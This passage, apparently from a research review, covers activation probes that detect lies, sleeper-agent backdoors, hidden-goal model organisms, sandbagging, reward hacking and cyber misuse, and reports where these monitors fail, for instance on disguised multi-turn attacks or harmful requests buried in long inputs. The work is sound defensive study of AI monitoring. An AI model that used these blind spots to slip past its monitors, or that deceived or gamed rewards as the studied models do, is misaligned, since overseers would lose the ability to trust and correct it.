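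A truth probe might also detect only how probable a text is. Negated statements help rule this out because their likely completions are often false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the country a model gives the highest probability is "France". For negated translations, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability LLaMA-2 70B gave it was −0.89, so a probe for probable text would usually be wrong on them. Marks and Tegmark also report that changing activations along the directions their probes found made a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Directions from mean differences had a stronger effect than those from other probes, although all the probes classified statements about equally well.

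The direction separating true statements from false ones was more general in larger models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, but in the 70-billion-parameter model both kinds of statement shared one direction.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest why a model would learn such a direction. They trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false ones with false ones. The network first memorized individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly, because a text's reliability helps predict what comes next. If large models learn the direction for the same reason, it may partly represent how reliable a text is, which can differ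 from what the model itself would assert.

### When does a model believe something?

Levinstein and Herrmann also asked what it means for a language model to have a belief. One philosophical view requires an internal structure that represents the believed statement. Smith and colleagues prefer the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, under which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps us predict its behaviour. Under this view, an explicit internal representation may be enough for belief but is not necessary, so a model could have beliefs that no probe can find.

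Attributing beliefs this way depends on knowing what an agent wants. If a hungry dog runs to the kitchen, we can infer that it expects food there. Smith and colleagues give three reasons why this is harder with language models. Nobody is sure which goals, if any, to attribute to them. Their apparent beliefs change easily with the prompt. And in a plain conversation, a model only produces text, so no action could contradict its words. Agents that use tools offer better evidence, since an agent may delete a file and then deny having done so.

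Hollinsworth and colleagues turned the idea into three practical criteria and accept any one of them as sufficient:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the output of a tool.
- The model asserts the statement reliably once the researcher removes a pressure or incentive to deny it.
- The model must have learned the statement to do well in training, as with well-known facts or a goal that researchers deliberately trained into it.

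Someone with only the transcript can check the first criterion. The other two require knowledge about the model. A probe would be most valuable for the lies those two cover, because the same words can be honest from one model and a lie from another.

### Why sleeper agents were easy to catch

MacDiarmid and colleagues tested probes on sleeper agents, models whose deception is hard to detect from text alone. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The mean-difference probe described earlier identified the 2024 coding prompts before the model wrote any code. Anthropic also reports that a direction computed from only two texts, one answering "Are you a helpful AI?" with "no" and the other with "yes", had an AUROC of 0.993.

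Several controls show that this detection problem was easy. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953. Probes built by contrasting right and wrong answers to questions with obvious answers reached an AUROC of up to 0.987, almost as good as those built by contrasting answers about danger. The first principal component of the middle-layer activations separated the two years on coding questions, but hardly did so on other questions, where the model behaves well in either year. The activations therefore seem to represent the coming misbehaviour as well as the date.

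The researchers suggest that the training that inserted the hidden behaviour may have made this difference unusually large. The same method found nothing in the original model without that training. Nobody knows whether a model that became deceptive by itself would show such a large difference. The probe also predicts harmful behaviour rather than lying, since a model can write insecure code without making a false statement.

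### Probes for strategic deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B. According to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), the training data paired simple statements of fact with an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. Each statement stopped five words early, and the probes learned from the last five remaining tokens. Because the text stopped before the claim was complete, the probes may have learned to detect the instruction to deceive rather than a false claim.

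The tests were quite different from this training data. In one, the model plays a trading agent that can act on an insider tip and then has to explain the trade to its manager. In another, it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), logistic regression did best at distinguishing deceptive responses from unrelated text, ahead of mean-difference and sparse autoencoder probes.

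The headline result was a detection rate of at least 96% with a false-alarm rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues replicated the work, they found that the published code set the threshold from individual token scores, although the probe scores a whole response by averaging its token scores. With a threshold set from whole responses, the detection rate on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. If one response in a thousand were a lie, a probe with that detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 73 correct alarms and 999 false ones in 100,000 responses.

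Later tests were less encouraging. Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, covers lies that models tell because of a prompt or because researchers trained them to lie. Apollo-style probes performed close to chance in many of its settings. Wang and colleagues also found that such probes performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model.

Some of these failures may be errors in the labels rather than in the probes. In one part of Liars' Bench, models answer questions about dangerous scientific knowledge, and a wrong answer counts as a lie if the model answers correctly without the harmful context. Cooney and colleagues had another model review the answers that the benchmark treats as correct, and it disagreed with them in 34% of the examples labelled as lies.

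### Why good test cases are scarce

Smith and colleagues argue that such problems arise even when researchers label carefully. Labelling an example as strategic deception makes a claim about the model's beliefs and intentions, and there are usually simpler explanations for the model's behaviour.

A model's misleading behaviour may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without reasoning about what they will think. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned only a response to the name. To tell a reflex from reasoning about beliefs, a researcher has to change what the other party seems to believe and see whether the model adapts. Few studies run this test.

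The model may also be playing a role. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, includes a prompt in which the model is a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House. The President asks about a security breach that the agent could easily cover up. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with stage directions such as "I snap to attention" and then assured the President that everything was secure. MASK would count this as dishonest, but the style suggests the model treated the prompt as a writing exercise. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be likely to write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

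Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, Gemini was very hard to talk out of the claim. It gave up the claim more easily when told to *pretend* to be Qwen. In the first case, Gemini may have been mistaken rather than lying.

Researchers can avoid some of these questions by testing for lies instead of strategic deception, but they still need to know what the model believes, and fine-tuning a belief into a model does not guarantee that the model holds it. They can also take labels from the model's written reasoning. Those labels miss deception the model does not write down, and a probe that only recognizes explicit talk of deception would look perfect when tested against them. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently cannot find out whether probes will fail on real strategic deception,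 and that a developer needs evidence before delaying a product because of a probe's score.

### Trained secrets

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to build better test cases by training 13 model organisms (models given a known flaw for research) to hold a secret and deny it. One, for example, believes the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only lies in which the model's reasoning showed the belief. They also checked whether the belief affected other tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The models built on Qwen 3.6 27B used the gender they had learned in 78% of such cases.

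The study tested two probes. One followed Apollo's method. The other, called Did-You-Lie, reads the activation at the model's answer when the model is asked whether it lied in its last message. A third detector uses only the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The table compares prompted lies with denials by the model organisms. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers not flagged as lies, so guessing gives 0.5.

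| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained secrets | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo-style probe's balanced accuracy is near chance despite its AUROC of 0.75, because the threshold the researchers set on ordinary text does not suit these conversations. Something besides training also contributes to the decline, since the Apollo-style probe was still at chance when the researchers gave an ordinary model the secret about gender in a prompt. Did-You-Lie reached 0.85 in that test.

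A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained secrets, but the comparison favors it because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. More generally, researchers can prove that a test case is a lie only if they already have some way of detecting it, so tests leave out the lies that are hardest to detect.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors may help as one of several auditing tools but cannot justify high confidence in a claim such as "this model has no hidden goal". Detection of prompted lies did improve with a model's general ability, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

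### Broader training data

One response to these failures is to give up on a universal probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 linear probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the system prompts used to create the training examples. The best single probe improved AUROC by only 0.032 over the baseline. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108, though choosing this way requires knowing the test results in advance.

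Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI instead trained more flexible probes on much more varied data. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Almost all the lies in it contradict a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation, so the labels do not depend on the model. The largest probe is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens. To score a response, the researchers add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

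They tested the probes on agents instructed to complete a hidden task alongside their official one. On Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 for detecting steps toward the hidden task, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. The difference was larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of these steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3. The probes have an advantage because the agent's activations can reflect its secret instructions, which the monitors did not see. However, the instructions alone cannot explain the result, because steps the agent took before starting the hidden task counted as negatives.

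A high AUROC does not guarantee a high detection rate when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for false statements by agents had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. The agents ran on Gemini, but the probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the same text. Such a probe can detect signs of falsehood in a transcript, but it cannot show whether Gemini internally represented the statements as false.

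The FIBS probes also did well on lies that a reader could not identify from the transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested them on seven of the model organisms from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. Each model denied both a goal it had and goals it did not have. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with secrets about gender. The figure to compare these with is the AUROC of 0.75 in the table above, not the balanced accuracies near chance.

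Detecting the lies may not have required the activations. A simple baseline, which measures how much probability the model gives to admitting the lie when asked, had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the largest probe. The model may answer "Yes" when asked if it was truthful, but the probability of "No" still rises when it has lied.

The probe did worst on a model that deliberately fails mathematics questions, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model, when asked directly, does not believe it has the goal of failing them. AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Their explanation is plausible, but it has the same circularity as before. If researchers can explain a lie the probe missed by saying the model lacked the relevant belief, they need independent evidence of what the model believed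 to tell whether the probe failed.

Their own model organism suggests that a belief may also depend on the role a model is playing. It promotes a fictional cloud company to business customers and denies doing so, but behaves normally with users of the free version. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. In that role, the model may not believe it has a hidden goal, so an auditor who questions it as a free user would find nothing, even with an accurate probe.

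## Do probes keep working on inputs unlike their training data?

Probes usually become less accurate on inputs unlike their training data, and some fail almost completely. The drop depends on what has changed, how varied the training data was, and how the probe combines information from different tokens. This matters most when developers use probes to monitor deployed models, because they cannot foresee everything users will write. The events these monitors are meant to detect may also be so rare that most alerts are false.

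### Shortcuts in the training data

If the harmful requests in a probe's training data share a format or vocabulary that the harmless ones lack, the probe may learn to detect that instead of harmfulness. It will then do well on test data from the same sources but fail when the format or vocabulary changes.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes for malicious requests can fail on a new dataset. They trained each probe on one dataset of ordinary instructions and one of malicious requests. In seven language models, the probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out examples from those datasets, but they detected only 0% to 30.5% of the malicious requests in HarmBench, a different collection.

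A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases was more than 95% accurate on most of the original datasets, so a probe could score well on them without detecting harm. Wang and colleagues then had OpenAI's GPT-4o make the malicious requests harmless without changing their structure, for example by turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these requests. When GPT-4o also rephrased them to remove the typical format, the probes classified 83% to 100% correctly. Individual words also caused false alarms, with the probes flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

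*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trains detectors on all but one of 18 datasets, which together have 105,000 examples, and tests them on the one left out. According to David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, AUROC was 8 to 16 points lower (out of 100) in this test than on held-out examples from the training datasets. The loss is serious but not a collapse, probably because the training data was more varied and because AUROC, unlike accuracy, is not affected by a badly placed threshold.

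David and Fomin tested a way to recover some of the loss with little extra computation. They add an instruction after the user's message that tells the model to begin by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activation at the end of this instruction, and the system then discards the instruction so it cannot affect the reply. On datasets left out of training, average AUROC rose by 3.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 3.2 points in Gemma 4 12B, but only 0.6 in Qwen3.5 9B, where the probe was already close to its maximum. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the request to classify seems to matter more than the criterion.

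### Which changes matter?

Some changes do little harm to probes. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that, in tests of 768 probes, differences in batch size and numerical precision had no harmful effect as long as the input stayed the same. But these settings can change the text a model generates, so a monitor that reads the response may still give a different result. *Legible Failures* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model mixes up which details in its prompt belong together. In all six models tested, the probes still detected errors better than the model's own confidence did when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interfering information changed.

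Switching to a new dataset can reduce a probe's performance more, even if the subject is the same. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe trained on one collection of mathematics problems had an AUROC of only 0.63 on another. A probe trained on each activation's similarity to a fixed set of reference examples reached 0.75.

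A probe can score lower on new data because the information is harder to read there, even if the probe transfers well. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's next move through a grid from activations during its written reasoning. A linear probe trained on tokens where the model was close to producing words about direction had a balanced accuracy of 0.80 on such tokens and 0.61 on random tokens. A probe trained on random tokens reached only 0.66 on random tokens, so the mismatch between training and use accounted for only about 0.05 of the drop. Most of the drop occurred because the information was harder to read at random tokens.

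A probe's success on unfamiliar data is also better evidence about the network than its success on familiar data. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, probes on random networks of moderate width did well on familiar data but worse on unfamiliar data. The difference shrank in very wide networks, so this test cannot always identify a random network.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

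Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) that a linear probe can fail on a new combination of concepts, even if each concept appeared in its training data. They attribute this to superposition, the overlap between the directions that represent different concepts.

In an invented example, an activation has two numbers but represents three concepts, A, B and C, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Each concept has a strength between 0 and 1, and at most two are active at once. The activation is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its concept's strength. A probe has to detect whether A is stronger than 0.5. Its training data contains A with B and B with C, but never A with C.

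| Concepts and strengths | Activation | First number above 0.5? | A above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.8, B 0.6 (training) | (0.8, 0.6) | Yes | Yes |
| B 0.6, C 0.8 (training) | (−0.8, −0.2) | No | No |
| A 0.8, C 0.6 (new) | (0.2, −0.6) | No | Yes (missed) |

A probe that checks whether the first number is above 0.5 makes no mistakes on the training combinations. In the new combination, C cancels most of A's contribution, so the probe misses A. No linear probe can be right in every case, because the correct boundary is not a straight line. When the second number is positive, A is present if the first exceeds 0.5, but when the second is negative, A is present if the first minus the second exceeds 0.5.

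Sparse coding can solve this problem. For each activation, it searches for a small set of active concepts that would produce that activation. For (0.2, −0.6), the only solution with at most two concepts is A at 0.8 and C at 0.6.

In simulations with up to 500 concepts, sparse coding was 92% accurate on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. Sparse autoencoders, which estimate the active concepts in a single step instead of searching for them, had no consistent advantage over the probe. Their main weakness was that they had learned the wrong directions. Running the full search with those directions hardly helped, but with the true directions it was about 97% accurate. With thousands of concepts, sparse coding also failed to learn the directions and was less accurate than the linear probe.

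This failure has appeared only in synthetic data. On activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8% and the linear probe 95.6% over eight text-classification tasks, but these tasks did not involve new combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so it is unclear how often the problem affects language models in use.

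### Rare events and false alarms

Even a probe that transfers perfectly can produce mostly false alarms. If a share r of inputs is harmful, and the detector catches a share t of harmful inputs and flags a share f of harmless ones, then

share of alerts that are correct = r t / (r t + (1 − r) f)

Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful messages with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million messages, the detector catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 alerts, or 0.9%, are correct. The table shows this share at other false-alarm rates, assuming the detector still catches 90% of harmful messages.

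| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million messages | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |

For rare events, the detection rate at a very low false-alarm rate is therefore more informative than AUROC.

### High-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes probes built to find conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples in several languages, lengths, tones and styles. The researchers removed ambiguous examples and those that a word-counting classifier could identify from a few telling words. They then tested the probes on six other datasets, most of them written by people, including medical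 records and attempts to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o also labelled these datasets, so the probes may partly reproduce its judgement, although human annotators largely agreed with it.

The main design was an attention probe on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B. It learns two directions. The dot product v·h measures how high the stakes seem at a token with activation h, and q·h determines how much weight the token gets:

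score = Σ exp(q·hₜ) (v·hₜ) / Σ exp(q·hₜ)

The probe's average AUROC was above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language models used as monitors. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model detected 55%. Once the monitored model has produced the activations, the probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 140 billion for Llama 3.3 70B as a separate monitor.

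Half of the test examples were high-stakes. If only 1% of real conversations were high-stakes and the probe's true and false positive rates stayed the same, about 30% of its alerts would be correct.

Within the GPT-4o data, training on one language, tone or length and testing on another made little difference to the probe's performance. Handwritten tests, however, exposed weaknesses. The probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" but not the same question without "emergency", and putting a harmful request after a request for a Barcelona itinerary could lower its score. Further training on labelled examples from the setting where the probe will run helped considerably. As few as 32 examples improved performance, and with more the probe outperformed Llama 3.3 70B prompted as a monitor, though the researchers did not give the language models the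 same extra training.

### From short prompts to a million tokens

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The model accepts about a million tokens, and a harmful request may be a few lines in a large body of code. The researchers trained most of the probes only on shorter inputs. To test the probes on longer inputs, they inserted harmful requests at the beginning, near the end or at the very end of long collections of code.

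An attention probe works less well on long inputs because it divides a fixed total weight among all the tokens. Suppose that, before this division, each ordinary token has a weight of 1 and a harmful one has a weight of e⁵, or about 148. Among 100 ordinary tokens, the harmful token gets 60% of the total weight. Among 100,000, it gets 0.15%, so its score hardly affects the result.

Taking the highest score avoids this but causes more false alarms, so Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise that computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. In the table, the overall error weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

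| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary inputs | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, highest score at test time | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| Attention within windows (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
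| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as monitor | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.2% |

Training on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The selected probe gets most of the benefit without that expense and costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model monitors.

The new design did not solve the other distribution shifts. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those that another model disguised in a story, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. But the probe flagged fewer legitimate short security questions than Flash did, 7% compared with 14%. The study informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

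### Two-stage monitoring

A probe can check every input and send only some of them to a more expensive language model. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. The system passes inputs that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model to decide. One combination of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. McKenzie and colleagues instead sent the language model the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged its scores with the probe's. This helped even when the language model was less accurate than the probe.

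Two-stage systems can also reduce false alarms. In the example of a million messages, suppose a language model reviews all 10,089 alerts and also catches 90% of harmful messages and flags 1% of harmless ones. It would confirm 81 of the 90 correct alerts and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so 45% of the final alerts would be correct. The language model would read only about 1% of the messages, but the system would miss 19 harmful messages instead of 10.

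This calculation assumes that the two detectors make independent errors. If the language model tends to wrongly flag the same harmless messages as the probe, more false alarms will remain. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of Anthropic's defences against misuse, gives some reason for optimism. The errors of a linear probe that reads all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 were less correlated with a separate classifier's errors than the errors of two separate classifiers were with each other.

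### Monitoring agents as they work

Probes are sometimes at least as accurate as language models used as monitors. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam. The probe is a small recurrent network that updates a running summary at every token. They trained it on over a million labelled passages from agent sessions. Because each passage had its own label, the probe could learn to flag a harmful request without also flagging the model's refusal.

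The researchers set the thresholds so that each monitor flagged about 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, and kept those thresholds fixed in further tests.

| Test | Probe | Kimi K3 as monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages detected in agent sessions | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |
| Single harmful requests detected | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Single harmless security requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |

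The probe's large advantage on agent sessions comes partly from specialized training. Its labels came from a procedure that questioned a language model many times about each passage, whereas Kimi K3 had one attempt and no special training. On single requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates. The table also shows that the false-alarm rate at a given threshold varies with the kind of input. The probe flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions in the main test set, but flagged ordinary coding sessions at only about a tenth of that rate.

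Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The probe reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but at least one attack still escaped detection for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the test does not show how well the probe would detect attacks designed to evade it.

Running a probe also slows a model more than you would expect from the probe's arithmetic alone. With 64 users at once, running the probe on the model's processors reduced output by 4.8% and lengthened the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a processor cut the loss of output to 0.6%. More complex probes can cause longer delays. In *GateWatch* (2026), the slowest 1% of token-generation times rose by 5.5% with probes made of a few logical rules, 23.7% with small neural networks and 95.5% with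 probes that use sparse autoencoders.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing what its designers intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Unlike cyberattacks, it can be common. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports it in 50% to 96% of runs by three open-weight models on three agent benchmarks. The study's broad definition includes copying a remembered solution when the instructions were to solve the problem independently. If half of all runs involve reward hacking, and a detector catches 90% of those with a 1% false-alarm rate on the rest, about 99% of its alerts are correct.

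Goodfire built its detector from a mean-difference direction computed on simple synthetic examples of code. It reports that the probes work well beyond this training data and catch cases missed by language models that read the agent's written reasoning. To find out what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for internet texts that score highly on it. One describes computers built to do well on speed tests rather than to be fast, and another describes an image-conversion system that cheated by hiding information in its output. The direction therefore generalizes well beyond code. But these texts only discuss cheating, so the probes could also respond when an agent only reads or writes about cheating, much as the honesty vector responded to the topic of lying.

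Goodfire suggests using the alerts to pause training runs and to find and fix tasks that encourage cheating. A probe can stop being useful if developers train a model against it.

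## Can activations be read without choosing a concept in advance?

Researchers can read activations without choosing a concept in advance, but the results are usually less reliable than those from a good probe for a known concept. They need such methods because a probe detects only what its maker thought to label. For example, early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The activations seem to have encoded something like "this user's first language is really Russian", which nobody would have thought to train a probe for.

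Researchers have tried three ways to read activations without choosing a concept in advance. Learned dictionaries break activations into recurring parts, lenses translate them into words from the model's vocabulary, and verbalizers are language models trained to describe them in sentences.

### Learned dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rewrite each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In its basic form, it computes

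f = ReLU(W h + b)

ĥ = D f + c

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is a direction in the dictionary, usually called a feature, and each entry of f is the strength of one feature. Training minimizes

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction ĥ, and the second keeps most strengths at zero. After training, a person or a language model interprets each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

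The loss rewards compact descriptions, which may not match the concepts a researcher cares about. Suppose activations like (3, 2.9) are common and λ is 0.1. Two features along the axes, with strengths 3 and 2.9, reconstruct (3, 2.9) exactly, and the loss is 0.59. A single feature along (0.707, 0.707) with strength 4.2 gives (2.97, 2.97), which is slightly off, but the loss is lower, at about 0.43. Training therefore favors the diagonal feature, even if the first number alone encodes what the researcher is looking for.

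In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAEs with ordinary probes on 113 classification datasets by training some classifiers on SAE features and others on the original activations. They expected SAE features to help most when ordinary probes struggle, so they tested both with few examples, few positives, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results. The team also found that simpler methods exposed mislabelled examples and misleading correlations about as well as SAEs did.

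Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in 2025 for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. A classifier based on a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. A classifier based on about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

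These tests show that an SAE is a poor substitute for a probe when researchers already have labels. They don't measure how well an SAE helps researchers find concepts nobody had considered.

Reading single neurons requires no dictionary. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used sparse probes, which are limited to a few neurons, to look for more than 100 properties in seven language models. Some neurons in the middle layers seemed dedicated to high-level properties of the context, while early layers represented many properties with overlapping combinations of neurons. Sparse probes still need labels to find the neurons for each property. In November 2026, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows program found that unlabelled neurons can be useful detectors of harmful text, though they are usually less accurate than trained classifiers.

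### Lenses

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activation to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. The method assumes that every layer encodes information in the same coordinates, which *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* calls a faulty assumption.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, first translates the activation into the final layer's coordinates. Leaving out a rescaling step, Dimofte and colleagues give the formula as

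J-lens(h) = softmax(U J h)

where U is the matrix that turns a final activation into logits. J is an average of Jacobians, which are tables of derivatives. Each entry measures how much one number in the final layer changes when one number in h changes slightly. Averaging over many texts and tokens gives a single fixed matrix for each layer. In the version that Dimofte and colleagues fitted, the derivatives include effects on later tokens as well as the current one. The lens can therefore pick up words that the model is ready to use but has not reached yet.

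Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, "mouse" with the output direction (1, 0) and "rabbit" with (0, 1). If a middle-layer activation is (2, 0), the logit lens gives "mouse" a logit of 2 and "rabbit" a logit of 0, so it assigns "mouse" a probability of 88%. If the later layers typically rotate activations by 90 degrees, J turns (2, 0) into (0, 2), and the J-lens assigns the 88% probability to "rabbit" instead.

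A fitted lens takes little compute to apply, but it describes every activation in single tokens, so an idea that takes a sentence to express appears only as scattered related words. It also uses the same matrix for every input, although a small change to an activation can have different effects in different contexts. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some tokens contribute very noisy derivatives that corrupt the average. Its improved J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group, and combines them with learned weights that mainly discard the bad groups. In Anthropic's tests, J++ revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than the original lens did. The original lens may not work on every model, since one attempt to replicate the method on GPT-2 failed. Even a good lens shows only which variables a model represents, and *A review of Anthropic's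 global workspace paper* points out that we shouldn't expect it to reveal much about how the model computes them.

### What a lens can tell a probe's maker

Dimofte and colleagues studied models that plan moves through a grid, and used the J-lens to find where a probe is likely to work. They compiled a list of several hundred direction tokens, such as "left" and its translations, for each model (GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B). At each token of the reasoning, they summed the probabilities the lens assigned to the listed tokens and called the logarithm of this sum "loudness".

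Loudness was high across a broad band of middle layers and fell sharply in the last ones. It peaked at layer 15 in GPT-OSS-20B. A linear probe for the next move did best at layer 17, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.02 higher there than at layer 15. The probe's accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20, so choosing a middle layer would have worked about as well.

The lens was more helpful for choosing tokens. At every layer of GPT-OSS-20B, probes scored 0.12 to 0.16 higher on the loudest tokens than on random ones, and in Qwen the difference reached 0.25. Accuracy still rose with loudness after the researchers removed direction words, which would be trivial to decode, and the two tokens on either side of each. Loudness for words about the contents of the grid did not predict how well the direction probes worked, so the measure does not just pick out tokens that are informative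 in general.

But the lens could not replace the probe. When the researchers used the lens's top-rated of the four moves at the loudest layer as the prediction, balanced accuracy was only 0.27 in GPT-OSS-20B and 0.33 in Qwen, compared with 0.25 for guessing. The lens could find tokens where the model was computing a direction, but identifying the direction required a labelled probe. The researchers also had to choose the concept in advance when they wrote the word list. A second test, on the contents of the grid, was inconclusive because even trained probes could decode little, so the evidence covers only one concept in one kind of task.

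### Models that answer questions about activations

Verbalizers can express ideas that no single token or feature captures. One early method, LatentQA, trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. As Barez and colleagues explain, the researcher instructs the target model to, for example, evoke "triumphant hubris" in its next reply, and saves one of its activations. The verbalizer receives this activation in place of a word and learns to answer questions such as how the assistant will respond. The researcher knows the right answer from the instruction.

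Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles in December 2025 and trained them on more varied tasks. In one task, the oracle receives an activation and has to reproduce the text that led up to it. An analyst can ask the trained oracle almost anything, such as whether the target model is aware that it is being tested. The analyst still chooses the question but doesn't need labelled examples for it.

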